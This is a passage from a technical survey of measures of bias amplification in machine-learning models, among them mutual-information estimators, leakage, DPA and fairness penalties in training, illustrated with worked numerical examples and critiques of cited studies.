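According to *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a low result from such an estimator does not show that mutual information is low. The paper also states that estimates from InfoNCE, another common version, cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, the number of examples that the network compares at once. For a batch of 64, the limit is 6 bits.

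The problem is more basic for IMI, because subtracting one lower bound from another gives neither a lower nor an upper bound. Suppose LEG and IND are both 0.20 bits, but the network estimates LEG as 0.19 and IND as only 0.15 because the predictions depend on age in a more complicated way than the labels do. Both estimates are correct lower bounds, yet their difference of −0.04 suggests that the model has removed dependence. If the labels had the more complicated pattern, the difference could suggest that the model had added dependence. The classifier estimates have the same weakness, since they too are lower bounds on average.

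When the labels and the groups are categories, the auditor can calculate LEG accurately from counts. Subtracting it from a lower bound on IND then gives a lower bound on IMI, apart from sampling error. A clearly positive result shows that the model adds dependence, but a negative one is inconclusive.

In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest recent comparison of these methods. They tested nearest-neighbour, neural and diffusion-based estimators on artificial data and on images with known mutual information. They found "no universal winner", as each class beat all the others on some tests. They think simpler benchmarks encouraged the conclusion that estimators needing more computation are always better, and they reject it. An audit with one score, one label and one attribute is low-dimensional,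 so nearest neighbours or a simple classifier are reasonable places to start.

Foresti and colleagues also identify difficulties that no estimator avoids. The number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the mutual information, and tiny amounts of noise can change its value. In the penny price list, for example, if ages are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 years, adding normal noise with a standard deviation of one penny to each price reduces the information about age from infinity to 3.3 bits. Noise with a standard deviation of one pound reduces it to 0.007 bits.

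### Intervals for dependence in the data

*Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (Rudoler, Asemota and Hooker, 2026) studies how to compute a confidence interval for an estimate of this kind. It estimates I(Y;A|X), the dependence between label and attribute among people with the same input features X. This quantity doesn't involve any model's predictions, so it describes the process that generates the data rather than a particular model.

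I(Y;A|X) still limits IMI. For a yes-or-no label, the best score that uses X but not A has a cross-entropy exactly I(Y;A|X) higher than the best score that also uses A. The earlier argument about ordinary training showed that SUF cannot exceed this excess, so the best score without A removes at most I(Y;A|X) of dependence.

Rudoler and colleagues first fit boosted decision trees that predict the label and the group together from the features. Their simplest estimate, which they call one-step, uses data held out from the fitting. It takes the ratio of the joint probability to the product of the two separate probabilities for each person, and averages the logarithm of that ratio. This has the same form as the classifier estimates of Steinberg and colleagues and can also be negative. Their preferred method, targeted maximum likelihood, adjusts the fitted probabilities to the held-out data until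 the estimated first-order error is close to zero. It then calculates mutual information from the adjusted probabilities, so the result cannot be negative.

They applied it to two datasets, and the intervals below are nominal 95 per cent intervals in nats:

| Data | Label | Attribute | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 49,531 people | Income above $50,000 | Male or female | 0.0008 | 0.0003 to 0.0014 |
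| Law School, 20,798 people | Passed the bar exam | White or not | 0.0001 | −0.0002 to 0.0005 |

By the argument above, the best score for the Adult data without sex as an input would remove only about 0.001 bits of dependence. The reduction is this small even though, in the same analysis, the average probability of a high income differs by 18 percentage points between men and women. The other features include each person's relationship to others in the household, with categories such as husband and wife, so sex itself adds little information.

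The coverage results are a reason to be cautious about the intervals. Rudoler and colleagues simulated data in which label and attribute were independent given the features, so the true value was zero. An accurate 95 per cent interval would contain zero in 95 per cent of simulations, and an accurate one-sided test at the 5 per cent level would wrongly detect dependence in 5 per cent.

| Simulation | Method | Average error (nats) | Intervals containing zero | False findings |
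|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 features, sample of 5,000 | One-step | −0.0186 | 3% | 0% |
| 30 features, sample of 5,000 | Targeted | 0.0006 | 97% | 9% |
| 3 features, sample of 10,000 | One-step | −0.0097 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 features, sample of 10,000 | Targeted | 0.0001 | 100% | 0% |

The one-step estimates were so far below zero that their intervals almost never contained zero. Targeting removed most of this error, but the intervals were still inaccurate. At exact independence, the term used to compute the standard error is zero for every person, so theory does not justify a normal interval. In that case, the test falsely detected dependence too often in one simulation and never in the other. Rudoler and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which weakens the evidence from the Adult interval, since that interval excludes zero by only 0.0003 nats.

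### Leakage and accuracy matching

Some researchers measure how often a classifier can guess the attribute, rather than estimating information. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, call this success rate "leakage" and the classifier an "attacker". They used photographs from COCO, which has labels for the objects in each picture, and imSitu, which has labels for what a person is doing. One attacker guessed the person's gender from the true labels, and another guessed it from the outputs of a model trained to predict those labels. The data for both attackers had equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be right half the time.

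With two equally common groups, the best possible attacker has a success rate of (1 + d)/2, where d is the total variation distance between the groups. If the attackers are good enough, leakage therefore grows from labels to outputs by half as much as that distance does. Leakage also cannot rise when separation holds, but it has no exact counterpart of IMI = SEP − SUF.

Wang and colleagues do not compare the model with the true labels directly. They first flip labels at random until these are only as accurate as the model, as measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of true labels that a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. The results, as percentages, were:

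| Data | True labels | Labels with random errors | Model | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 67.72 | 60.53 | 70.46 | 9.93 |
| COCO, balanced | 53.15 | 52.85 | 63.22 | 10.37 |
| imSitu | 68.26 | 56.46 | 76.93 | 20.47 |
| imSitu, balanced | 53.99 | 53.20 | 74.83 | 21.63 |

In the balanced versions, each label occurred about equally often with men and with women. This nearly removed the leakage from the labels but left the amplification as large as before. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on unlabelled things in the pictures. If children appear more often with women and also more often in pictures of cooking, for example, a model may use children as evidence of cooking.

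The random flipping corrects for the information that ordinary mistakes destroy. If a model makes many errors unrelated to gender, its predictions leak less about gender than the true labels do, which could hide a systematic dependence that the model adds elsewhere. Without the correction, the amplification would be only 2.74 points for COCO and 8.67 for imSitu.

But accuracy matching also changes the comparison. Labels with random errors satisfy separation, so the model is now compared with an equally inaccurate one that satisfies separation, instead of with the true labels. For the 100 applicants, flipping a fifth of the results at random gives the rates of the equal-errors model, with an IND of 0.0104 bits. Another model that was right about 80 applicants might predict a pass for 58 per cent of men and 42 per cent of women, for an IND of 0.0185 bits. This model adds 0.008 bits compared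 with the matched labels, but removes 0.0105 bits compared with the true labels, which have 0.029. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the pattern of the model's errors, while the second shows whether its predictions depend on sex more than real outcomes do.

The published amplification is harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues gave the attacker yes-or-no labels in one case and the model's raw numerical outputs in the other. Raw outputs can reveal far more than the decisions that follow from them, as in the music example, so some of the 10 and 20 points may come from the difference in format. Wang and colleagues also call each leakage figure a lower bound, because their attackers may have missed patterns. The amplification is therefore again a difference between two lower bounds.

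### Directional Predictability Amplification

Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, propose a replacement for leakage called Directional Predictability Amplification. It reverses the attacker's task. One attacker predicts the true label from the attribute, and another predicts the model's prediction from the attribute. If Q_Y and Q_Ŷ measure how well they succeed, then

DPA = (Q_Ŷ − Q_Y) / (Q_Ŷ + Q_Y)

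Tokas and colleagues keep the random flipping of labels and repeat it several times to get an interval. They also define a version of the measure for models that predict the protected attribute. In this version, the attackers use the true label to predict either the true attribute or the model's prediction of it.

The division puts the result between −1 and 1 and makes it relative. Tokas and colleagues argue that a rise in bias from 0 to 0.05 is more worrying than one from 0.90 to 0.95, although the absolute change is the same. DPA is 1 in the first case and 0.03 in the second. (They print about 0.06 for the second, which is the increase divided by 0.90 instead of by the sum.) The drawback is that any rise from zero gives a DPA of 1, so a rise from 0 to 0.0001 gets the same score as one from 0 to 0.95.

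A larger problem is that an attacker can often predict labels correctly even when they do not depend on the protected attribute. Suppose an employer hires 25 per cent of men and 25 per cent of women, and a model recommends 10 per cent of each, all of whom the employer hired. Neither labels nor predictions depend on sex, so IMI is zero. But an attacker who always answers "reject" matches the model's predictions 90 per cent of the time. The model is 85 per cent accurate, and after 15 per cent of the labels are flipped at random to match that accuracy, the same attacker is right about 67.5 per cent of them. With the attacker's accuracy as the measure of success, DPA is 0.14. Tokas and colleagues accept that their measure treats unequal counts as bias, and they recommend Wang and Russakovsky's measure for data such as hiring records.

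Their COCO experiment used models that predict gender. They covered up more and more of the person in each picture, so that the model had to rely on the surroundings. As a reference, they estimated how much of the model's evidence came from outside the person. For a model called ViT, the results were:

| | Original | Partly masked | Fully masked | Whole box masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Unbalanced data* | | | | |
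| Evidence from outside the person | 0.383 | 0.433 | 0.446 | 0.525 |
| DPA | −0.015 | 0.137 | 0.602 | 0.809 |
| Leakage amplification | 0.037 | 0.072 | 0.094 | 0.027 |
| *Balanced data* | | | | |
| Evidence from outside the person | 0.457 | 0.468 | 0.483 | 0.493 |
| DPA | 0.023 | 0.028 | 0.038 | 0.104 |
| Leakage amplification | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

DPA rose with the reference at every step. Wang and Russakovsky's measure did the same for the unbalanced data but was zero throughout for the balanced data. Leakage amplification followed no consistent pattern.

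This support is weaker than it appears. A DPA of 0.809 means that the attacker did more than nine times as well with the model's guesses as with the true genders. Under some measures of success, this can happen simply because the unbalanced data contained more men and the model predicts "man" for almost everyone once the person is hidden. This explanation would fit both the steep rise in the unbalanced data and the much smaller one in the balanced data. Leakage amplification measures how predictions of objects reveal gender, so it would not be expected to track a model's guesses about gender. IMI has the same scope.

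A second experiment, on imSitu, is closer to what IMI measures. It ranked nine models by how strongly the concept of gender influenced their activity predictions. DPA gave the same ranking for balanced data, and for unbalanced data it swapped only the fifth and sixth models. But the DPA values all lay between −0.002 and 0.004, and the tables for this experiment give no intervals, so it is hard to know how reliable the ranking is.

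### Does DPA depend less on the attacker?

Tokas and colleagues also claim that the relative scale makes the result less sensitive to the choice of attacker. When they varied the size of the attacker's network, on artificial data and on imSitu, DPA hardly changed, while a version without the division varied widely.

However, the two versions are on different scales. Dividing by a large number reduces any variation, just as heights vary by smaller numbers in metres than in centimetres. A fair comparison would divide each version's variation by its typical value, or check whether different attackers rank the models differently.

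If a better attacker doubles both Q_Y and Q_Ŷ, the undivided difference doubles but DPA stays the same. This probably explains part of their result, because they measured success by the inverse of the attacker's error, which can vary by large factors. If a better attacker instead raises both by the same amount, only the undivided difference stays the same. Dividing by the sum never changes the sign, because the sum is positive, so an attacker that makes the undivided difference negative also makes DPA negative.

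The attacker's flexibility matters in the example from the discussion of binning, where most women's predictions fall in the middle half of the range and most men's fall outside it. A logistic regression that assumes a steady trend finds none in the predictions and identifies sex correctly half the time, while a flexible attacker is right 80 per cent of the time. When given the labels instead, both are right 60 per cent of the time.

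| Attacker | From labels | From predictions | Difference | On the relative scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 60% | 50% | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| Flexible | 60% | 80% | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The relative figures are smaller but disagree just as seriously about whether the model has added dependence.

For yes-or-no outcomes and a few groups, an auditor does not need an attacker, because the counts already show how well the attribute predicts the label and the model's output. When an attacker is needed, the auditor can compare candidates by their cross-entropy on new people. Apart from sampling error, a lower cross-entropy means a tighter lower bound on the mutual information. The auditor can therefore try several attackers and keep the best one for the labels and the best one for the predictions, even if they are different kinds of model. The final estimates should come from fresh data,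 because the chosen attackers look better on the data used to choose them than they really are.

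## Lowering the dependence during training

A developer who finds that a model adds dependence can train it again with a penalty for dependence in the loss:

loss = prediction error + μ × dependence

The prediction error is usually cross-entropy, and the dependence can be IND, SEP or SUF. The weight μ determines how much accuracy the model can lose for a given reduction in dependence. Kamishima and colleagues' prejudice remover has this form, with IND as the penalty.

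A penalty on IND also works for IMI. LEG depends only on the data, so subtracting it from IND changes the loss by a constant and doesn't change which model is best.

### What each penalty rewards

Penalising IND lowers IMI directly. Penalising SEP lowers the upper limit on IMI, because IMI ≤ SEP. Penalising SUF works in the opposite direction, because IMI ≥ −SUF, so a smaller SUF limits how much dependence the model can remove. Three extreme models for the 100 applicants show what each penalty accepts:

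| Model | IND | SEP | SUF | IMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts a fail for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.029 | −0.029 |
| Predicts every result correctly | 0.029 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes all men, fails all women | 1 | 0.971 | 0 | 0.971 |

The lowest possible IMI is −LEG, and any prediction independent of sex achieves it, including a useless constant. An IND penalty penalizes even a perfect predictor if the labels depend on sex. A SEP penalty is zero for both the perfect predictor and the constant, and a SUF penalty is zero for a model that only outputs each applicant's sex. Only the prediction error in the loss keeps training from producing these useless models, so a very large μ is risky.

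A developer who wants to avoid adding dependence, but doesn't want to remove any, could penalise IND only when it exceeds LEG. The penalty would be zero for a perfect predictor, but also for the model that is right about every man and wrong about every woman, so the developer would need a SEP penalty as well.

Penalties based on information also weaken as the gap between the groups' pass rates shrinks. For two groups of equal size with pass rates near one half, IND is about 0.72 × gap², so its slope is proportional to the gap. To produce the same gradient, μ has to be ten times as large at a gap of 2 percentage points as at 20.

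### Penalties on probabilities

Training adjusts a model in tiny steps, but a count of yes-or-no decisions changes only when someone crosses the cut-off. Xu and Monnier and colleagues therefore add up probabilities instead. An applicant with a predicted pass probability of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a pass and 0.3 of a fail. Xu's penalty on SEP takes three steps for each batch of training examples:

1. Separate the people by their true label.
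2. Within each label, average the predicted probabilities for each group and for everyone.
3. Calculate the divergence of each group's average from the overall average, then average these divergences, weighted by the number of people in each group and label.

Leaving out the separation by label gives a penalty on IND.

These penalties measure the information in outcomes drawn at random from the scores, which can be much less than the information in the scores themselves. For a yes-or-no outcome, the IND penalty is zero whenever the groups have the same mean score. Suppose again that every woman scores 0.5, while half the men score 0.2 and half score 0.8. The penalty is zero, although the scores reveal everyone's sex. A cut-off at 0.6 would accept half the men and none of the women. If the groups are equal in size, those decisions have an IND of 0.311 bits. A developer who plans to use a cut-off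 should therefore measure IMI again on the final decisions.

Regression can have the opposite problem, a penalty stricter than the developer wants. Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, consider developers who want only equal average predictions across values of the attribute. Common dependence penalties push towards full independence, which can reduce accuracy even when the averages are already equal. Petrulionyte et al. instead penalise the variance of the average prediction across values of the attribute. On a benchmark built from 21 datasets and on data about crime in American communities, their methods gave a trade-off between accuracy and this variance that was competitive with or better than that of existing methods. Such a penalty controls gaps in means, like those in ITV, but can leave IMI high.

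### How one penalty affects the other criteria

Hertweck and Räz provided early evidence on how the penalties interact. They trained logistic regression on three datasets and raised μ from 0 to 100:

| Data | People | Label | Attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | Creditworthy | Sex |
| ProPublica | 6,167 | Rearrested within two years | Race |
| Adult | 30,162 | Income above $50,000 | Race |

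The IND penalty lowered both IND and SEP. The SEP penalty also lowered both, although on the Adult data it improved SEP only at low values of μ. The SUF penalty barely improved SUF, and it lowered SEP only on the German data. Penalising SEP did not reliably improve SUF.

Hertweck and Räz explain this pattern by splitting each gap into parts. IND is part of SEP but not of SUF, so lowering IND tends to improve only SEP. SUF has little room to improve because it is closely tied to accuracy, which cross-entropy already rewards. They also tried targeting the parts that SEP and SUF share. An extra reward for accuracy changed little, and a penalty on balance, I(Y;Ŷ|A), reduced accuracy substantially.

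The identity IND + SUF = LEG + SEP gives a more exact account. Since LEG is fixed,

change in SUF = change in SEP − change in IND

SUF improves only when SEP falls by more than IND does. If a penalty lowers SEP by 0.01 bits and IND by 0.02, SUF must rise by 0.01. Hertweck and Räz did not calculate IMI, but their IND and SEP penalties both lowered IND, so they lowered IMI by exactly the same amount.

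They evaluated each model on people it had not trained on. This matters because a penalty, like any part of the loss, can fit peculiarities of the training sample. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) compares ordinary training with three fairness penalties and finds that neural networks can be less fair on new data than on their training data. The size of the difference depends on the data and the training method.

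The neural networks that Hamman and Dutta trained on the Adult data, where LEG is 0.037 bits, also fit the theory. The independence penalty gave an IMI of −0.024 bits, and the sufficiency penalty gave only −0.004 bits. But their table has no unpenalised model for comparison, and a cut-off can make IMI negative without any penalty, so the sufficiency penalty may have changed nothing. The table also omits accuracy, so it is unclear whether the three combinations of penalties that removed all information about gender left the models useful.

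### The trade-off between separation and utility

Xu studies how much utility a model must give up to reduce SEP, measuring utility by I(Ŷ;Y), the information the prediction provides about the label. The best achievable utility at each level of SEP forms a curve called the Pareto frontier.

Xu proves that the frontier is concave if a developer may choose between models at random and reveal which one made each prediction. The choice does not depend on the person, so the utility and SEP of the mixture are weighted averages of the models' values. Mixing two models can therefore reach any point on the straight line between them, and such mixtures can come arbitrarily close to every point on the frontier. Concavity means that each further equal reduction in SEP lowers utility by at least as much as the one before.

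IND, SUF and IMI average in the same way. If a firm uses the perfect predictor for a random half of the 100 applicants and fails the rest, IND is 0.0145 bits and IMI is −0.0145. Keeping the choice of model secret lowers IND to 0.0097 bits, because a fail is then weaker evidence of the applicant's actual result.

Xu also gives conditions under which a trade-off is unavoidable. The model's other inputs, X, must contain no information about the attribute beyond what the label contains (X ⊥ A | Y). Every label must also occur in every group, because otherwise the label could reveal the group, and a model could use the attribute without violating separation. Under these conditions, no model with a SEP of zero has more utility than the best model that ignores the attribute.

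The proof takes a model that uses the attribute and satisfies separation, then feeds it the same attribute value, say "man", for everyone. For people with a given label, X has the same distribution in both groups, and so does the original model's prediction. The altered model therefore gives the same distribution of predictions for each label as the original. It has the same utility without using the attribute, so using the attribute did not increase the original's utility.

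In this setting, access to the attribute can change the sign of IMI. Suppose that for the 100 applicants, X is a reference that is positive for 80 per cent of those who pass and 20 per cent of those who fail, whatever their sex. The best scores are:

| Inputs | Utility | SEP | SUF | IMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference only | 0.278 | 0 | 0.019 | −0.019 |
| Reference and sex | 0.297 | 0.971 | 0 | 0.971 |

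Adding sex to the score raises its utility by 0.019 bits. This equals the SUF of the simpler score, because both are the information that sex gives about the result once the reference is known. But the new score takes four values, one for each combination of sex and reference, so everyone's sex can also be read from it. With a cut-off at 0.5, the two scores lead to the same decisions.

Real inputs such as CVs will often violate the condition on X. Xu treats it as an idealisation and notes that, when it doesn't hold, a model without the attribute may have a positive SEP.

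### Xu's penalty in practice

Xu divides the prediction error and the SEP penalty by the sizes of their gradients, which determine how strongly each changes the network. This counteracts a penalty's tendency to weaken as the gap closes. A setting λ then splits the weight between the error and the penalty, from 0 (error only) to 1 (penalty only). When Xu didn't divide by the gradient sizes on census data about occupations, the models had much lower utility.

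The main comparison uses five-fold cross-validation and networks with two hidden layers. The Adult task is to predict income, with gender as the protected attribute, and the COMPAS task is to predict reoffending, with race as the attribute. The Bank task is to predict whether each of 45,211 customers will open a term deposit, with marital status as the attribute. The CelebA task is to predict whether people are smiling in 202,599 photographs of faces, with gender as the attribute.

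Among the rival methods, adversarial training penalises the model when a second network can predict the group from the model's internal features. FR-Train gives the second network the prediction and the true label. Fair Dummy penalises differences between real group memberships and artificial ones drawn at random for each label. InfoFair uses a learned estimate of information, and FairDRO gives more weight to groups with high losses.

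The table shows each method's best AUROC among models whose gaps between groups in false positive and false negative rates average at most 0.01. These rates are computed with outcomes drawn at random from the scores. AUROC is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. A dash means the results include no model within the 0.01 limit.

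| Method | Adult | COMPAS | Bank | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu's SEP penalty | 0.793 | 0.697 | 0.880 | 0.894 |
| Fair Dummy | 0.736 | 0.688 | 0.623 | – |
| Adversarial | 0.599 | 0.500 | 0.518 | – |
| FR-Train | 0.511 | – | 0.507 | – |
| InfoFair | – | – | – | 0.500 |

Xu's penalty had the highest AUROC on all four datasets, by a wide margin on Bank. Adversarial training was more accurate on Bank within the same limit, at 88 per cent compared with 83 per cent for Xu's penalty. But its AUROC there was at most 0.518, so the adversarial models could barely tell likely customers from unlikely ones. Their accuracy was high only because most customers had the same outcome.

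On Adult, leaving out gender did almost as well as Xu's penalty. An ordinary network without gender as an input had an AUROC of 0.793 and an error gap of 0.012, just over the limit. With a looser limit of 0.05, Fair Dummy slightly outperformed the penalty on Adult, and FairDRO nearly matched it on CelebA.

The penalty was also less successful for decisions made with a cut-off. On Adult and CelebA, it met a limit of 0.02 only at λ = 1, where the loss no longer rewards correct predictions and AUROC was about 0.5. With a limit of 0.05 on CelebA, its decisions were 83.5 per cent accurate, compared with 84.3 per cent for a method that enforces equal error rates directly. A penalty that equalises average probabilities is likely to have this weakness, because equal averages do not guarantee equal shares above a cut-off. Xu emphasises the opposite problem, noting that several rival methods on CelebA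 looked fair after a cut-off although their probabilities still depended on gender.

Xu's last task has 20 occupations and nine racial groups. Among models with a SEP of at most 0.005, the best AUROC was 0.600 with the penalty and 0.590 with FR-Train. The penalty's standard deviation across folds was 0.018, so this difference is not convincing. The best penalty model had a SEP of only 0.001, so outcomes drawn from its scores added at most that much dependence on race. Xu reports stable results for batches of 512 to 4,096 people, but each training fold contained only about 2,060 people, so the two largest settings were nearly the same.

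### Several attributes and more than two outcomes

Monnier and colleagues designed their framework, MIFair, for combinations of protected attributes. It treats each combination as a separate group and penalises the mutual information between the group and a chosen variable. The variable can be the prediction, which gives IND, or the prediction among people with a positive label, which gives half of the separation criterion. It can also be whether the prediction is correct, which tests for equal accuracy.

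On Adult, Monnier and colleagues combined sex, race and whether a person lived in a family, each with two values, into eight groups that ranged from 2 to 48 per cent of the data. They trained a small network with five random seeds and compared the groups in pairs. A weight of about 0.16 on IND brought every gap in the rate of positive predictions within 20 percentage points, a common but generous tolerance. Bringing the gaps among people with positive labels within the same tolerance required a weight of about 13. Only a quarter of the people had positive labels, and Monnier and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the shortage of data this created for small groups.

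Penalising only differences in accuracy barely narrowed the gaps in positive predictions. Among people with positive labels, it made some gaps wider.

MIFair also works when there are more than two outcomes. Monnier and colleagues trained an image network to classify hair in CelebA photographs as blond, brown or black, with groups defined by sex and by whether the person was labelled chubby. The strongest penalty cut IND by 96 per cent and accuracy by 9.1 per cent. Because information grows with the square of a small gap between groups, this cut leaves typical gaps at about a fifth of their original size.

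They compared MIFair with an earlier method that directly penalises differences between each group's rate of positive predictions and the overall rate. The comparison used Adult, with 20 groups defined by sex and race. "Total gap" is the sum of those differences over all groups:

| Penalty strength (share of maximum) | Accuracy, MIFair | Accuracy, rival | Total gap, MIFair | Total gap, rival | IND, MIFair | IND, rival |
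|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.6% | 84.6% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.0283 | 0.0283 |
| 0.5 | 83.4% | 76.0% | 0.610 | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.32 |
| 0.75 | 82.7% | 67.6% | 0.541 | 0.086 | 0.012 | 0.035 |
| 0.9 | 78.8% | 60.2% | 0.191 | 0.081 | 0.0045 | 0.0054 |

MIFair was more accurate than the rival method at every strength, but the rival had smaller total gaps. About 75 per cent of people in the data have low incomes, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be about 75 per cent accurate and have no gap. The rival barely beat that model at half strength and did worse at higher strengths, so it is a weak baseline. Its IND of 0.32 must also be wrong if it describes the same predictions as the total gap of 0.021, because predictions with so small a gap could carry at most about 0.08 bits.

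Monnier and colleagues do not report LEG, so their results do not show whether the unpenalised models added any dependence. The one for the eight groups seems not to have. Its IND was 0.0037, or 0.005 bits if the figure is in nats, while LEG for sex alone is 0.037 bits on Adult. Including more attributes cannot lower LEG, so the network's IMI was about −0.03 bits or lower. Its IND may have been this low because strong weight decay, a separate penalty on large weights, kept its predictions close together. The IND figure could also be a misprint, since the unpenalised network in the comparison with the rival had an IND almost eight times as large.

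Monnier and colleagues also disregard their own warning that raw information values for different notions of fairness are not generally on the same scale. They conclude that the unpenalised network was less biased in accuracy than in positive predictions because its value was 0.0019 for accuracy and 0.0037 for positive predictions. These two values alone do not support that conclusion, although the gaps between pairs of groups do.

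## From a measured difference to a judgement of unfairness

Neither a positive IMI nor an IMI of zero settles whether a model is unfair, partly because the labels may be wrong.

### Biased labels as a baseline

Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but their data record only whom the police arrest again. Hertweck and Räz consider two groups of equal size who use drugs at the same rate. The police often search members of group A and rarely search members of group B, so they arrest more people from group A for possession. They point out that a model that predicts arrests accurately will then predict more arrests for group A, and will be less accurate about actual drug use.

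Some invented rates show what this does to IMI. Suppose 20 per cent of each group use drugs, and the police arrest half of the users in group A but only a tenth of those in group B. The arrest rates are then 10 and 2 per cent. One model predicts every arrest correctly, and another identifies every drug user:

| Model | Correct about arrests | Correct about drug use | IMI, arrests as label | IMI, drug use as label |
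|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts every arrest | 100% | 86% | 0 | 0.022 |
| Identifies every user | 86% | 100% | −0.022 | 0 |

With arrests as the label, the first model has perfect accuracy, and its SEP, SUF and IMI are all zero. It passes every check in the earlier sections while reproducing the unequal searches exactly. The second model predicts drug use perfectly, yet measured against arrests it violates both separation and sufficiency, with a SEP of 0.007 bits and a SUF of 0.029 bits.

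### Worldviews and disparity amplification

Yeom and Tschantz deal with this problem by distinguishing the label Y from the quality that really matters for the prediction, which they call the construct and write as Y′. In the example, Y is arrest and Y′ is drug use. If d(V) is the total variation distance between two groups' distributions of V, a model shows disparity amplification when

d(Ŷ) > d(Y′)

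Under this criterion, a gap in the predictions is acceptable up to the size of the real gap between the groups.

Usually nobody can measure Y′, so disparity amplification can't be tested for directly. Yeom and Tschantz use the definition to work out which measurable test suits each belief about the labels. They want every model that passes the test to be free of disparity amplification, and a model that predicts Y′ perfectly to pass.

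They apply this to two worldviews that Friedler and colleagues described in 2016. Under "We're All Equal", Y′ is independent of the attribute, so any gap in the labels comes from how people collected them, and the suitable test is independence. Under "What You See Is What You Get", Y′ equals Y, and the suitable test is separation.

Yeom and Tschantz think that neither worldview is likely to hold in practice, so they add a family of worldviews in between. In the α-Hybrid worldview, a share α of the gap in the labels is real:

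d(Y′) = α × d(Y)

The matching test requires d(Ŷ) to be at most α × d(Y). When α is 1, a model passes if it does not widen the gap in the labels, which for yes-or-no outcomes means ITV is zero or less. For the 100 job applicants, whose pass rates differ by 20 points, the predictions may then differ by up to 20 points. Someone who thinks half of the gap comes from a biased test would allow only 10 points. By that standard, even a perfect predictor of the test results amplifies the disparity, although its ITV and IMI are both zero.

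If α is too high, models that amplify the real disparity can pass, and if it is too low, accuracy suffers. For example, if the applicants' results are correct but the firm insists on equal pass rates in the predictions, the model's accuracy, averaged over the two groups, cannot exceed 90 per cent. The choice can also have legal consequences. Yeom and Tschantz cite *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that an employer had broken the law by discarding the results of a job-related test because of a racial gap in performance. They want social research and public dialogue to determine α.

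The same reasoning works in bits. The dependence that the predictions add to the real quality is

I(Ŷ;A) − I(Y′;A) = IMI + [ LEG − I(Y′;A) ]

The bracket is the dependence that the labels add to the real quality. If the labels are correct, it is zero and IMI is the right measure. If the groups are equal in real quality, I(Y′;A) is zero and the whole sum is IND. In every other case the bracket is unknown and cannot be calculated from the labels and predictions alone. The value of α does not carry over directly, because halving a gap cuts the information to about a quarter. Someone who thinks that half of the applicants' 20-point gap is real should therefore allow only about a quarter of the legacy.

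Since α cannot exceed 1, the hybrid worldviews do not cover labels that hide a real difference. Suppose a disease affects 20 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men, but doctors miss half of the women's cases. The medical records show 10 per cent for both, so LEG is zero. A model that detected every case would have an IMI of 0.014 bits, and the dependence it adds would correct the records. The insurance model that removed luck from drivers' costs also had a positive IMI, although its labels were accurate.

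### A new route through the degree

An overall comparison can also miss a change in how the attribute affects the outcome. Ashurst and colleagues describe a model that scores CVs by imitating human reviewers. Each applicant has a degree in maths or statistics, and the reviewers give either degree 5 points. They then unfairly add a point for men and subtract one for women, so every man scores 6 and every woman 4.

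The model's only input is the degree, and the developer trains it to minimise squared error. Men make up 80 per cent of the mathematicians, and women make up 80 per cent of the statisticians. The best prediction is therefore 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6 for a mathematician and 4.4 for a statistician.

If the two degrees are equally common, the model's scores average 5.36 for men and 4.64 for women. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 0.72, so ITV is −1.28. The reviewers' scores reveal every applicant's sex, so LEG is 1 bit. The degree gives only 0.278 bits of information about sex, so IMI is about −0.72 bits. SEP is zero because the label already reveals an applicant's sex and the prediction adds no further information about it.

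All these figures suggest an improvement, even though the model marks down applicants with statistics degrees, which the reviewers never did. It does so only because most statisticians are women. A man with a statistics degree also gets 4.4, well below the 6 the reviewers gave him.

An auditor who sorts causal routes into fair and unfair could easily miss this. In a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley, the researchers treated a direct effect of sex on admission as unfair, but an effect through the applicant's choice of department as fair. The CV model would pass by the same rule, since sex affects its scores only through the degree.

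Ashurst and colleagues therefore compare labels and predictions one route at a time. A path-specific effect, PSE(V), is the change in the average of V when the attribute changes from the baseline group to the other group along the chosen routes only, with everything else as it would be for the baseline group. The path-specific introduced effect is the growth in its size:

PSIE = |PSE(Ŷ)| − |PSE(Y)|

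With men as the baseline, the effect through the degree is the change in average score when men's degrees are replaced by women's and nothing else changes. The reviewers' scores stay at 6 because they don't depend on the degree. The model's average score falls from 5.36 to 4.64. The introduced effect through the degree is therefore 0.72 − 0 = 0.72.

| | Reviewers | Model given the degree | Model given degree and sex |
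|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between men and women | 2 | 0.72 | 2 |
| Information about sex (bits) | 1 | 0.278 | 1 |
| Size of direct effect of sex | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Size of effect through the degree | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |

In the last column, the developer adds sex as an input. The model no longer penalises statistics, but it copies the reviewers' discrimination in full. Ashurst and colleagues warn that methods for blocking an unfair route may shift its effect onto one that people consider fair, as leaving out sex does here.

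The same thing can happen when the labels are fair. Suppose men score higher because they have more coding experience, which is relevant to the job, and the model's only input is still the degree. The model will again give statistics graduates lower scores because more of them are women.

Ashurst and colleagues define the introduced effect only for averages, but the same comparison works for mutual information in bits. If only the route through the degree is active, the reviewers' scores carry no information about sex and the model's scores carry 0.278 bits. The model therefore adds 0.278 bits along that route, although its overall IMI is −0.72 bits.

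### What the calculation requires

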